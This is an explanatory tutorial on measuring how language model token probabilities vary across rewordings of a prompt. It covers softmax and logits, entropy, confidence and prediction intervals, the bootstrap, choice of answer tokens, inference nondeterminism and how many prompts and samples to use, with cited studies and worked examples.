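# Estimating uncertainty in language model token probabilities across varied prompts

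## What a token probability is and why it changes with the prompt

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers use these probabilities to study what a model has learned. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", that seems to be evidence that it has learned the fact. But the 0.9 applies only to that exact wording. After "France's capital city is", the probability might be 0.95 or 0.5, and a researcher who has tried only the first prompt can't tell which. Estimating uncertainty across prompts means measuring one token's probability under many wordings of the same request, then estimating how much it would vary under untried wordings. Most of the statistics is elementary, but it is harder to distinguish the several quantities that are all called uncertainty.

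### From text to probabilities

A token probability is the probability that a model assigns to one particular next token after one particular prompt. *Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, each of them a single character, a fragment such as "ing" or a whole word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends in "A:", most of the probability should fall on "Charles". Once "Charles" is added to the prompt, most of it should fall on "Darwin".

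These numbers come out of the last step of the network. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers, and *Transformers*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes what follows: multiplication by an "unembedding matrix", then a function called the softmax. In the small model that Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* takes apart, the list has 768 entries, and the multiplication turns them into 50,257 raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

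```
p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_V))
```

Here z_i is the logit of token i and V is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0. Their total is 23.8, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the first logit falls to 2, the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves every probability unchanged. A token's probability can also fall while its own logit stays the same. If the second logit rises from 1 to 3, the first token's probability drops from 0.84 to 0.49. So when a new wording lowers the probability of the right answer, that answer's logit may have fallen, or another answer's may have risen.

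### One question in two wordings

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewords the question "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" as "After Arthur Balfour, who became the British Prime Minister?" The answer is Henry Campbell-Bannerman. Suppose the first token can only be "Henry", "Herbert" (for Herbert Asquith, Campbell-Bannerman's successor) or "David" (for David Lloyd George), and that their logits, which are invented here, are 3, 1 and 0 after the first wording and 2, 1 and 0 after the second. The probability of "Henry" is then 0.84 after the first wording and 0.67 after the second.

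Both figures are exact, each for its own string of tokens. "Henry" is the most likely token both times, so a user whose software always picks the most likely token would see the same first word and not notice that its probability had changed. But the model has no single probability of "Henry" given the meaning of the question, at least until someone decides which wordings count and how much weight each gets.

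The two figures can differ because the model's input is a sequence of tokens, and two sequences with the same meaning lead to the same output only to the extent that training has brought them together. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measures the disagreement as the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which is about 0.24 for 0.84 and 0.67. The paper also reports that in Llama3.2-3B, a small open model, the internal representations of two prompts with the same meaning started very close together and moved steadily apart with each layer. An image classifier examined for comparison mostly brought pictures of the same class closer together. The paper then uses the distance between two prompts to derive an approximate upper limit on the difference in log probability. A high limit allows a large difference but does not require one, so this result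 is better at explaining why wording can matter than how much it matters.

Liu and Chu also ran 500 questions from each of several test sets through 12 templates, which are sentence patterns with a slot for the question. In nine of their eleven models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the logits than the question did. This may overstate the template's effect on probabilities, because a template that raises every logit by the same amount adds to the variation without changing any probability. The result also may not hold for larger models, since the largest in the study had only 4 billion parameters.

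For larger models, there is evidence from the answers themselves. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to reword 5,437 simple factual questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. A single rewording produced a wrong answer for 9.9% of the questions, and at least one of five rewordings did so for 26.0%. Yu and colleagues switched off random sampling in the tested models so that they could attribute the errors to the wording. GPT-5 had the lowest error rates of the eight models tested. Everyday rephrasing probably causes fewer errors, because the rewording model was trained with rewards for provoking them. Another language model checked whether the rewordings preserved the questions' meaning, and it may have missed some changes.

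### Four things called uncertainty

A single prompt can produce a flat distribution, in which several tokens have sizeable probabilities. The usual measure of flatness, which Chen and colleagues use, is entropy, the sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign reversed. Entropy is 0.52 for the first Balfour wording, 0.83 for the second, and 1.10 for three equally likely tokens, which is the maximum for three tokens. Anyone with the full set of probabilities can calculate entropy exactly, but interpreting it is harder. A model might divide its probability between "Henry" and "Sir" because the same correct answer can begin in two ways, and Chen and colleagues give the example of "rise" and "increase" in a stock market forecast.

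Sampling noise appears when a researcher draws answers at random from the model after one fixed prompt and counts them. A hundred draws after the first Balfour wording should give about 84 answers that begin with "Henry", but 80 or 88 would be unremarkable. More draws reduce the noise, and reading the probability directly removes it. Chen and colleagues favour direct reading, partly because sampling results also depend on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. Direct reading is not always possible, because closed commercial models typically expose only a limited number of the highest probabilities.

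Between-prompt spread is how much a token's probability varies across prompt wordings, such as the gap between 0.84 and 0.67 for two wordings. It depends on both the model and the set of wordings. Testing more wordings measures the spread more accurately but does not eliminate it.

Cox and colleagues found that this spread can help predict which answers are wrong. They took six answers from GPT-3.5 to each trivia question and used the disagreement among them as the predictor. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the predictions scored 79.0 when all six answers came from one wording and 84.9 when each came from a different wording. For the base version of Llama 2, with twelve answers to each question, using several wordings instead of one raised the score by less than one point. The benefit of rewording seems to depend a good deal on the model.

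When a researcher has only sampled answers, sampling noise can be mistaken for between-prompt spread, because two wordings with identical probabilities will still produce different counts. To account for this, Cox and colleagues calculate that with six draws from each wording, about 17% of the variance would appear to be between wordings even if wording had no effect on the model's probabilities. For the chat version of Llama 2, the figure was 38% on the trivia questions.

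Finally, the researcher is uncertain about the average probability over many wordings. Two wordings give an average of about 0.75 for "Henry", but the average over two hundred might be 0.6 or 0.9. Trying more prompts reduces this uncertainty without changing the model. "Epistemic" uncertainty ordinarily means uncertainty that more data would reduce, but Cox and colleagues use the term for the variance between wordings, which more data does not reduce. They use "aleatoric" uncertainty for the average variance of the answers within one wording.

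### Intervals and the bootstrap

Suppose a researcher draws 20 wordings at random from a large collection and finds that "Henry" has an average probability of 0.70, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.13. A 95% confidence interval is a range for the average over the whole collection, and the standard formula gives 0.64 to 0.76. A 95% prediction interval is a range meant to contain the probability under one new wording, and it runs from 0.42 to 0.98.

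Now suppose the researcher tries 500 wordings and gets the same average and standard deviation. The confidence interval narrows to between 0.69 and 0.71. The prediction interval barely moves, to between 0.44 and 0.96, because the wordings differ from one another as much as they ever did. Someone who reports only the first range may leave readers thinking that the model's response hardly varies. (The prediction interval here assumes that the probabilities follow a bell curve, which fails when they crowd against 0 or 1.)

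The "confidence" in "confidence interval" is a property of the procedure. If many researchers each drew their own 20 wordings and calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average. The interval does not measure how sure the model is. For example, an interval of 0.02 to 0.04 is narrow, but the model gives that token very little probability.

The bootstrap estimates such intervals by resampling. The researcher draws 20 values at random from the 20 measured probabilities, returning each one before the next draw, and averages them. After several thousand repetitions, the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages serves as an approximate confidence interval. The method does not assume that the probabilities follow a bell curve, but it uses only the wordings already collected. If those are 20 near-copies of one question, the researcher will get a narrow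 interval but learn very little about other ways of asking it.

### Confidence and correctness

Researchers also call a model confident when it gives a token a high probability, but a confident model can be wrong. If "Herbert" received a probability of 0.95 under every wording of the Balfour question, each distribution would be far from flat and the probability would barely vary between prompts, but the answer would still be false.

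Answers with higher token probabilities tend to be right more often. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify 100,000 news items as good or bad for a company's share price, and ranked the answers by how far the token probability was from 0.5. The model was right about 64.7% of the time in the top fifth and about 51% in the bottom fifth, close to guessing. Share prices are hard to predict, so the link is probably stronger for plain facts. The experiment supports using token probabilities to rank answers by reliability, but not reading a probability of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

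Asking the model how sure it is gives another quantity. Chen and colleagues gave the model the same news item repeatedly, and its stated confidence averaged 0.03 higher after the random draw had produced the label "A" than after it had produced "B".

### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model does in terms of its internal parts. It usually starts with a behaviour, such as answering a question correctly, and looks for the circuit, the subset of components and connections that produces it. If the behaviour vanishes when the prompt is reworded, the explanation may cover only the original wording. Yu and colleagues show a case in which Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered "Greek" to a question but answered "film" to one rewording and "English" to another. In the later layers, the model built up a preference for the correct token when given the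 original question, but the rewordings shifted that preference towards an incorrect one.

Even when a model's behaviour stays the same across prompts, the mechanism may differ. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found two groups of templates for a single task whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no overlap. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants, and in 86 of them the circuit from one variant worked on the other but not the reverse. Larger changes of format can matter too. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) located components that one model needed for a given fact in one question format, such as multiple choice. Removing them had little effect on the same fact in other formats.

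Part of a circuit can stay the same when a prompt is reworded. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested reworded prompts that ask a model to rate sentences. The components of the old and new circuits overlapped by more than 45% in every comparison, although some of the connections between components changed.

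## Choosing the probability to estimate and the prompts to use

A researcher who wants to know how strongly a model favours "Henry" as the answer to the Balfour question must decide which number to calculate for each prompt, which tokens count as the answer, and which wordings to include. These choices can reverse a comparison between two models, so it is best to make them before looking at the results.

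### Four quantities that can disagree

Let p_i(t) be the probability of token t after prompt i, z_i(t) its logit, and w_i the weight given to prompt i, with the weights adding up to 1. Four quantities are in common use:

```
average token probability        = sum over i of  w_i * p_i(t)
share of prompts ranked first    = sum over i of  w_i * (1 if t is the most likely token, else 0)
average renormalised probability = sum over i of  w_i * p_i(t) / (total p_i of all tokens in A)
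average logit difference         = sum over i of  w_i * (z_i(t) - z_i(u))
```

Here A is a fixed set of allowed answers, such as "Henry" and "Herbert", and u is one competing token. The logit difference equals the natural logarithm of p_i(t) / p_i(u), so a researcher can calculate it from the two probabilities.

In this hypothetical example, two models each receive two equally weighted wordings of a prompt. Model A assigns "Henry" a probability of 0.98 and "Herbert" 0.01 after one wording, but 0.30 and 0.40 after the other. Model B assigns them 0.55 and 0.15 after both. Many other tokens make up the remaining probability.

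| Quantity for "Henry" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Share of prompts ranked first | 50% | 100% |
| Average renormalised probability | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Average logit difference from "Herbert" | 2.15 | 1.30 |

Models A and B each lead on two of the four measures. The share of prompts on which the token ranks first matters most to someone whose software always picks the most likely token, but a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 0.9. The share is also uninformative when it is zero, so very rare tokens need separate methods.

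The logit difference has no upper limit, so one prompt with a very large difference can dominate the average, as Model A's first wording does here. But it can still change substantially when probabilities hardly move. In a two-token vocabulary, raising one token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the logit difference. The logit difference also isolates one comparison, because the difference between "Henry" and "Herbert" stays the same if "The" takes probability from both in equal proportion. That makes it a good choice for studying the mechanism behind a particular preference.

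With only two allowed answers, the renormalised probability carries the same information as the logit difference, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, although their averages can still disagree, as they do in the table. A weakness of the renormalised probability is that it doesn't show how much total probability the allowed answers had before renormalising.

### Which tokens count as the answer

Most models have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a preceding space, and one could reasonably read the probability of either after a prompt that ends in "Answer:". *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that the literature has no agreed convention, and that even Lighteval, a widely used evaluation package, is inconsistent across datasets. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, puts a space before each letter in the list of options so that the letter is the same token in the list and in the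 answer.

If a researcher measures the wrong answer tokens, their total probability can be close to zero. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a task in which Qwen3 models read a note and then chose a lettered option. When the note contained the answer, the option tokens with a leading space had a median total probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Without the space, the median was 1.000. Renormalising over the spaced tokens would still have produced ordinary-looking probabilities that added up to 1. The error would also have been hard to notice from the models' picks, because the tokens with and without the space gave the same pick on at least 231 of 240 rows for each of three models. Researchers can catch this error by printing the most likely tokens for a few prompts and reporting the total probability of the answer set every time.

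Synonyms cause a milder version of the problem. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) points out that "computer" and "PC" split the probability between them even when both are right, which lowers the probability of whichever one the researcher measures. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this cannot change the top answer if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. If those two have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, the second would still rank below the first even if the remaining 0.15 all belonged to its synonyms. But the top answer's probability, which is the quantity being estimated here, may still be too low.

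The remedy is to choose a set of acceptable tokens and add up their probabilities. Chen and colleagues suggest building the sets from a dictionary of synonyms or by automatic clustering, or avoiding the problem with an instruction that restricts the model to a few labels. First tokens need some care, because "Sir" could lead to "Sir Henry" or to "Sir Winston". For an answer of several tokens, the probability is a product:

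```
p(s_1, s_2, ..., s_n | prompt) = p(s_1 | prompt) * p(s_2 | prompt, s_1) * ... * p(s_n | prompt, s_1, ..., s_(n-1))
```

If the model assigns probability 0.60 to "Henry", 0.20 to "Sir", and 0.70 to "Henry" after "Sir", then the two acceptable openings, "Henry" and "Sir Henry", have a total probability of 0.60 + (0.20 × 0.70) = 0.74. Adding "Henry Campbell" as a third opening would count it twice, because the 0.60 for "Henry" already includes it.

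The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so each extra token can only lower it. *OLMES* warns that comparing whole answers by probability therefore favours short ones. Comparing the probability of one answer across several wordings of the question avoids this bias.

### When the answer follows a stretch of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The first token might then be "First" or "Let's", and its probability has almost no bearing on the final answer. The probability of the answer token at the end is not much more useful, because the reasoning before it has usually determined the answer. The useful quantity is the probability, given only the prompt, that the model will reach a given answer. There are too many possible lines of reasoning to list, so the researcher has to sample complete responses and count how many reach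 that answer. With 300 responses and a true probability of 0.4, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.03.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, extend this to every point in a response with a method they call Forking Paths Analysis. It works as follows:

1. The model writes one response, the "base path", and the researcher records the most likely tokens at each position.
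2. At each position, the researcher takes every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, attaches it to the text before that position, and has the model write 30 completions.
3. A second model extracts the final answer from each completion.
4. The researcher combines the answers into an outcome distribution, written o_t for position t:

```
o_t(a) = sum over tokens w of  p(w | text before t) * (weighted share of completions after w that end in answer a)
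```

The weights in the last bracket are the completions' probabilities. Random sampling already favours likely completions, so this weighting probably tilts o_t further towards them than a plain count would.

A statistical model then estimates where o_t changes abruptly. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify the actress born on a certain date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the response named Mia Sara instead. From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. A confidence estimate would have been about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

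Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses to a task about joining the last letters of names, in 43% for a general-knowledge test, and in none for a simple coin-flip puzzle. Some changes came at unexpected places, such as an opening parenthesis in a maths problem. The method used about a million tokens per response and was tested only on GPT-3.5, so it is unclear how often current reasoning models show such changes.

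It may be possible to estimate o_t with less computation. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, trained a linear predictor to estimate o_t from the internal state of Llama-3.2 3B. On ten maths questions, its error was 0.11, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.19 for a predictor that used a different model's internal state on the same text. However, training the predictor still requires resampled responses, and ten questions is a small sample.

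Forking Paths Analysis keeps the prompt fixed and changes the text after it, so it does not measure how much results vary between prompts. A researcher would have to repeat the sampling for each wording of the prompt to measure that. Drawing only complete responses from the start would take much less compute than resampling at every token.

### Ways to vary a prompt

The table lists the usual ways to vary a prompt. "Few-shot examples" are solved examples placed before the question, and a "system message" is a general instruction that comes before the user's text.

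| What changes | What stays fixed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template | The fact and, usually, the form of the answer | Each filled-in sentence is grammatical and asks for the same thing |
| Machine paraphrase | Only the intended meaning | The meaning, preferably with two human readers |
| Few-shot examples | The wording of the question | No example contains or hints at the answer |
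| Formatting, such as line breaks or "Q:" for "Question:" | Every content word | The answer still begins with the same token |
| Irrelevant added words | The whole original prompt | The addition carries no information about the answer |
| System message | The user's text | The message does not change the task or the style of the answer |

Templates offer the most control. A researcher can insert hundreds of facts into the same dozen templates, as Liu and Chu did, and separate the effect of the template from the effect of the fact. But a dozen templates written by one author may all share that author's style.

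Machine paraphrasing produces far more variants. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to reword the instructions for 25 tasks, producing an average of just over 200 versions per task. The model either reworded an existing instruction or described the task and then wrote new instructions, sometimes in separate steps with some worked examples. Small edits sometimes had large effects. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. These are small, old models, and performance is not the same as token probability, but the opposite signs suggest that a wording's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

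Mizrahi and colleagues did not vary few-shot examples, but they cite three studies that found similar sensitivity to the number of examples. Irrelevant words seem to matter less, at least in one setting. When Chen and colleagues added strings such as "Doubt, anxiety, mistrust, uncertainty, hesitation" to their stock-news prompts, GPT-4o's token probabilities did not move toward or away from 0.5. Adding a statement that analysts disagreed about the news did move them closer to 0.5. Because that statement is evidence, adding it changes the question, so the new prompt should not be treated as a variant of the original.

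System messages and formatting can also move the answer without changing what the model would eventually write. "Answer in full sentences" might shift probability from "Henry" to "The" while the model remains just as likely to name Campbell-Bannerman. In that case the researcher needs the probability of the whole answer or a prompt that forces a short one. (It is also possible to add noise to the model's numerical representation of a single prompt, with no rewording at all.)

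### Checking that the meaning survived

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as units of language with the same meaning but possibly different words and structures. Shared words are a poor test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but have no words in common. Deleting "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning, even though nearly every word stays the same. Some substitutions work only in context. For example, "financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about a deposit but not in one about a boat.

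A stricter test for factual questions is whether both wordings have exactly the same correct answers. "Who was a British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" differs only slightly from the original question, but Winston Churchill is now a correct answer.

Human checks help but are imperfect. An annotator working with Mizrahi and colleagues accepted 90% of the machine paraphrases for one benchmark and 84% for another. A second annotator, who checked a sample of 375, agreed with the first on more than 90%. This agreement is weak evidence of careful checking, because almost all the paraphrases were valid and two annotators who accepted everything would also have agreed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 for the first benchmark and only 0.49 for the second.

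Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that manual checking is unnecessary for comparing the performance of models. Checking matters more when measuring between-prompt spread. Suppose 18 valid wordings all give "Henry" a probability of 0.84 and two faulty ones give it 0.05. The two faulty prompts raise the standard deviation from 0 to about 0.24 and make the model look unstable. Whoever judges whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning should not see the model's output, because discarding paraphrases that change the answer would remove the instability that the researcher set out to measure.

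### Every average depends on its weights

The average of about 0.75 for "Henry" gives equal weight to the two Balfour wordings (0.84 and 0.67). If nine users in ten choose the first wording, the average over users is 0.82. Equal weights are a reasonable convention when nobody knows how often people use each wording, but they still assume both wordings matter equally.

The convention of equal weights also depends on whether the researcher counts instructions, paraphrasing methods or templates. For one of their benchmarks, Mizrahi and colleagues had 2,186 valid instructions, and 1,234 of them came from a single paraphrasing method. Weighting every instruction equally would give that method 56% of the total weight. Weighting each method or each template equally instead might change the average.

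What a confidence interval describes depends on these choices. If GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote all the paraphrases from one seed question, the interval is for the average over the paraphrases that model tends to write from that seed. It does not cover the questions people actually type, which would require a sample of real prompts. An interval computed from ten hand-picked templates is even harder to interpret, because the templates are not a random sample from any population.

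### Comparing token probabilities with known chances

We usually don't know what a token's probability should be, but games of chance are an exception. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, used them to test GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat. They wrote ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin" and "Pick a Shakespeare play", and a second version of each that added "fair", "randomly" or "uniformly at random". They drew five responses to each prompt and averaged the responses' probabilities. The table gives half of the results, with the plain prompt before the slash and the more specific one after it.

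| Scenario | Theoretical probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.999 | 1.0 / 0.998 |
| Die roll | 0.167 | 0.96 / 0.924 | 0.3 / 0.593 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 / 0.2 | 0.979 / 0.4 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 / 0.13 | 0.6 / 0.994 |
| Month and day | 0.0027 | 0.36 / 0.028 | 0.6 / 0.6 |

Every response was a valid outcome, but both models output "heads" every time, even though they could give the correct odds in follow-up conversations. So a token's probability is the chance that the model will generate that token, which can be very different from the model's estimate of an event's probability. Someone who wants that estimate should ask for it in the prompt.

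The study averages the probability of whichever answer the model happened to give, so the result may not be the probability of any particular answer. If a model gave "4" a probability of 0.6 and each other face of the die 0.08, the average would approach about 0.39 over many samples. Toney-Wails and Wails also describe GPT-4.1's probability of 0.028 for a date as nearly perfect because it is only about 0.02 too high, but it is ten times the theoretical value. The study uses only one wording per condition, so it can't separate the effect of asking for randomness from the effect of changing the prompt at all. DeepSeek-Chat gave its card a higher probability when told to choose at random, which may be an effect of wording alone.

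### Missing probabilities and unstable ones

The interfaces that Toney-Wails and Wails used returned only the 20 most likely tokens. A token missing from that list has a nonzero probability no higher than that of the twentieth token, so a researcher can calculate the average once with missing tokens set to zero and once with them set to their upper limits, and report both.

Chen and colleagues renormalise over the returned tokens to calculate entropy. This works well when those tokens account for nearly all the probability, but if they account for only 0.80, a token at 0.40 rises to 0.50. Toney-Wails and Wails instead assign the missing 0.20 to an artificial "other" token, so the 0.40 does not change.

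Some interfaces return no probabilities. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support log probabilities. When probabilities are unavailable, researchers can estimate them by sampling repeatedly and counting the outputs, which adds noise, or use a model whose weights are public.

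Even a complete set of probabilities may change when the researcher runs the same prompt again. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process requests in batches of varying size, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), this is the main reason identical requests give different results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another.

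Differences that large are uncommon. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times alongside other randomly chosen prompts, on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For about 90% of the token probabilities they recorded, the highest and lowest values were less than 0.01 percentage points apart, and for roughly 1% the gap reached 5 points. The 90% figure overstates how stable the probabilities are, because most of those recorded were close to zero and had little room to vary. The logits varied by similar amounts across all probabilities, but the softmax turned this into sizeable changes only for probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8.

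The number format greatly affects how much batching changes a model's predictions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's predictions for text processed alone and in a batch of 32. The most likely token changed in 320 of 32,640 predictions with bfloat16 (a common 16-bit format), in 45 with another 16-bit format, and in none with 32-bit numbers. With bfloat16, the change in the gap between the top two logits had a standard deviation of 0.084. For two evenly matched tokens, a change of that size moves the probability of one from 0.50 to about 0.52.

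These studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no such effect between batches of 2 and 64. They also found that the differences vanished for texts of 512 tokens, so the result may depend on software details and prompt length.

Rounding is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.17 between the two Balfour wordings, but it might fully explain a gap of 0.02. Researchers who run their own models can use 32-bit numbers, which take about twice the memory, or software designed to give the same result at every batch size. Those who can do neither should run some prompts repeatedly to see how much the results vary. They should also mix the templates randomly across batches, because running each template in its own batch would make rounding differences look like an effect of the wording.

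## Deciding how many prompts to use and calculating the interval

After choosing a quantity to estimate and a prompt distribution, a researcher must decide how many prompts to run and, if the model returns only text, how many answers to sample for each prompt. Adding prompts is usually a better use of the budget than sampling more answers per prompt, because repeated sampling from one prompt gives no information about the other wordings.

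### New prompts or repeated samples

Suppose a researcher draws n prompts at random, samples k answers to each, and records the share of answers that begin with "Henry". The average of the n shares estimates the average token probability. This estimate can be wrong because the sampled prompts happen to give "Henry" a higher or lower average probability than the whole distribution of prompts does, and because each share differs by chance from that prompt's exact probability.

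Let B be the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the token probability across the prompt distribution. Averaging over n independent prompts divides this by n, so the choice of prompts contributes B/n. A single answer after prompt i either begins with "Henry" or doesn't, which has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and a share based on k answers has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/k. If W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the distribution, sampling contributes W/(nk). The sampling error averages zero whichever prompts the researcher drew, so the two errors are uncorrelated and their variances add:

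```
variance of the estimated average = B/n + W/(n*k)
```

The standard error is the square root of this variance. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for benchmark items and repeated calls to a model.

Suppose a token has B = 0.12 and W = 0.13, and the researcher can draw at most 12 samples. For outcomes that either happen or don't, B + W always equals m(1 − m), where m is the average probability, so m is 0.5 for this token.

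| Design | B/n | W/(nk) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 12 samples | 0.120 | 0.011 | 0.36 |
| 4 prompts, 3 samples each | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.20 |
| 12 prompts, 1 sample each | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.14 |
| 12 prompts, probabilities read directly | 0.010 | 0 | 0.10 |

The sampling term is the same in every design that uses 12 samples, so spreading them over more prompts reduces only the other term. A researcher who used one prompt would also have no way to estimate B. The usual formula for a proportion would give a standard error of about 0.10, when the true figure is 0.36. (Cox and colleagues' trivia results for GPT-3.5 also favour spreading samples over several wordings.)

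Taking one sample per prompt is the best design for estimating the average probability, but it can't show how much the probability varies between prompts. The token would appear in a random half or so of the samples whether every prompt gave it a probability of 0.5 or half the prompts gave it 1 and the other half gave it 0. Distinguishing these cases takes at least two samples from each of several prompts.

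Repeated samples also make sense when new prompts take many more resources than new samples. If writing and checking a new wording takes as many resources as c samples, the variance for a given total budget is lowest at about k = √(cW/B). With c = 25 and the values above, k is five samples per prompt. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) uses a simpler rule, which Evan Miller proposed in 2024. In the notation used here, more samples stop being worthwhile once W/k is far below B. Ten samples per prompt would reduce W/k to 0.013, about a ninth of B.

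### When the study covers many questions

The advice changes somewhat if the goal is an average over many questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for N questions, n wordings and k samples, which simplifies to:

```
variance = (question variance)/N + (wording variance)/n
           + (interaction variance)/(N*n) + (sampling variance)/(N*n*k)
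```

The interaction is the part of a wording's effect that differs from one question to the next. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, and the terms for wording made up 2.7%. Messing found that, with the same budget, asking each question three times in the same words gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding new questions first and new wordings after the questions ran out.

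Wording can still matter for a single question despite the 2.7% figure. A wording that raises the probability of the right answer on one question and lowers it on another has little effect on the average over both. When N is 1, B includes both the wording and interaction variances, and there are no other questions to offset the effect.

*Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, recommends using at least three phrasings of each question, sampling each phrasing only once, and including as many questions as the budget then allows. This is sensible for estimating a benchmark average, but the interval formulas show that three phrasings are far too few for estimating the probability of one token after one request.

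### How many prompts are enough

If the researcher can read probabilities directly, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96√(B/n) on either side of the average. To get a chosen half-width d, the researcher therefore needs about

```
n = (1.96/d)^2 * B
```

prompts. With B = 0.12, an interval of plus or minus 0.10 takes about 46 prompts, and plus or minus 0.05 takes about 184. If the model returns only text and the researcher draws one answer per prompt, B + W replaces B, and the first figure rises to 96.

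B is unknown at the start, so the usual approach is to run 10 or 20 prompts, estimate B, and then decide how many more to run. Another option is to plan for the worst case. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25, and about 96 independent prompts are enough for an interval of plus or minus 0.10 for any token. A hundred prompts made from four templates would not be enough to guarantee this, because they are not independent.

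### Three completions over ten prompts

In this invented example, a researcher reads the probabilities of three completions directly after ten prompts each.

| Completion | Probabilities after the ten prompts | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .92 .95 .90 .94 .88 .93 .96 .91 .89 .92 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| B | .97 .10 .85 .05 .90 .30 .75 .02 .60 .46 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
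| C | .50 .52 .48 .51 .49 .50 .53 .47 .50 .50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

The intervals come from the t formula, where s is the standard deviation of the n probabilities:

```
confidence interval = mean ± t * s / sqrt(n)
```

The multiplier t is larger than 1.96 because s is an estimate. It is 2.26 for ten prompts, 3.18 for four and 4.30 for three. For Completion B, the interval is 0.50 ± 2.26 × 0.37 / √10, or 0.50 ± 0.26.

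B and C have the same mean, but C's probability stays close to 0.50 across these prompts, while B's ranges from 0.02 to 0.97. With only ten prompts, the confidence intervals reflect this difference. With 1,000 prompts and the same spread, B's interval would shrink to about 0.48 to 0.52, nearly as narrow as C's is now, but B's probability would still vary just as much with the wording.

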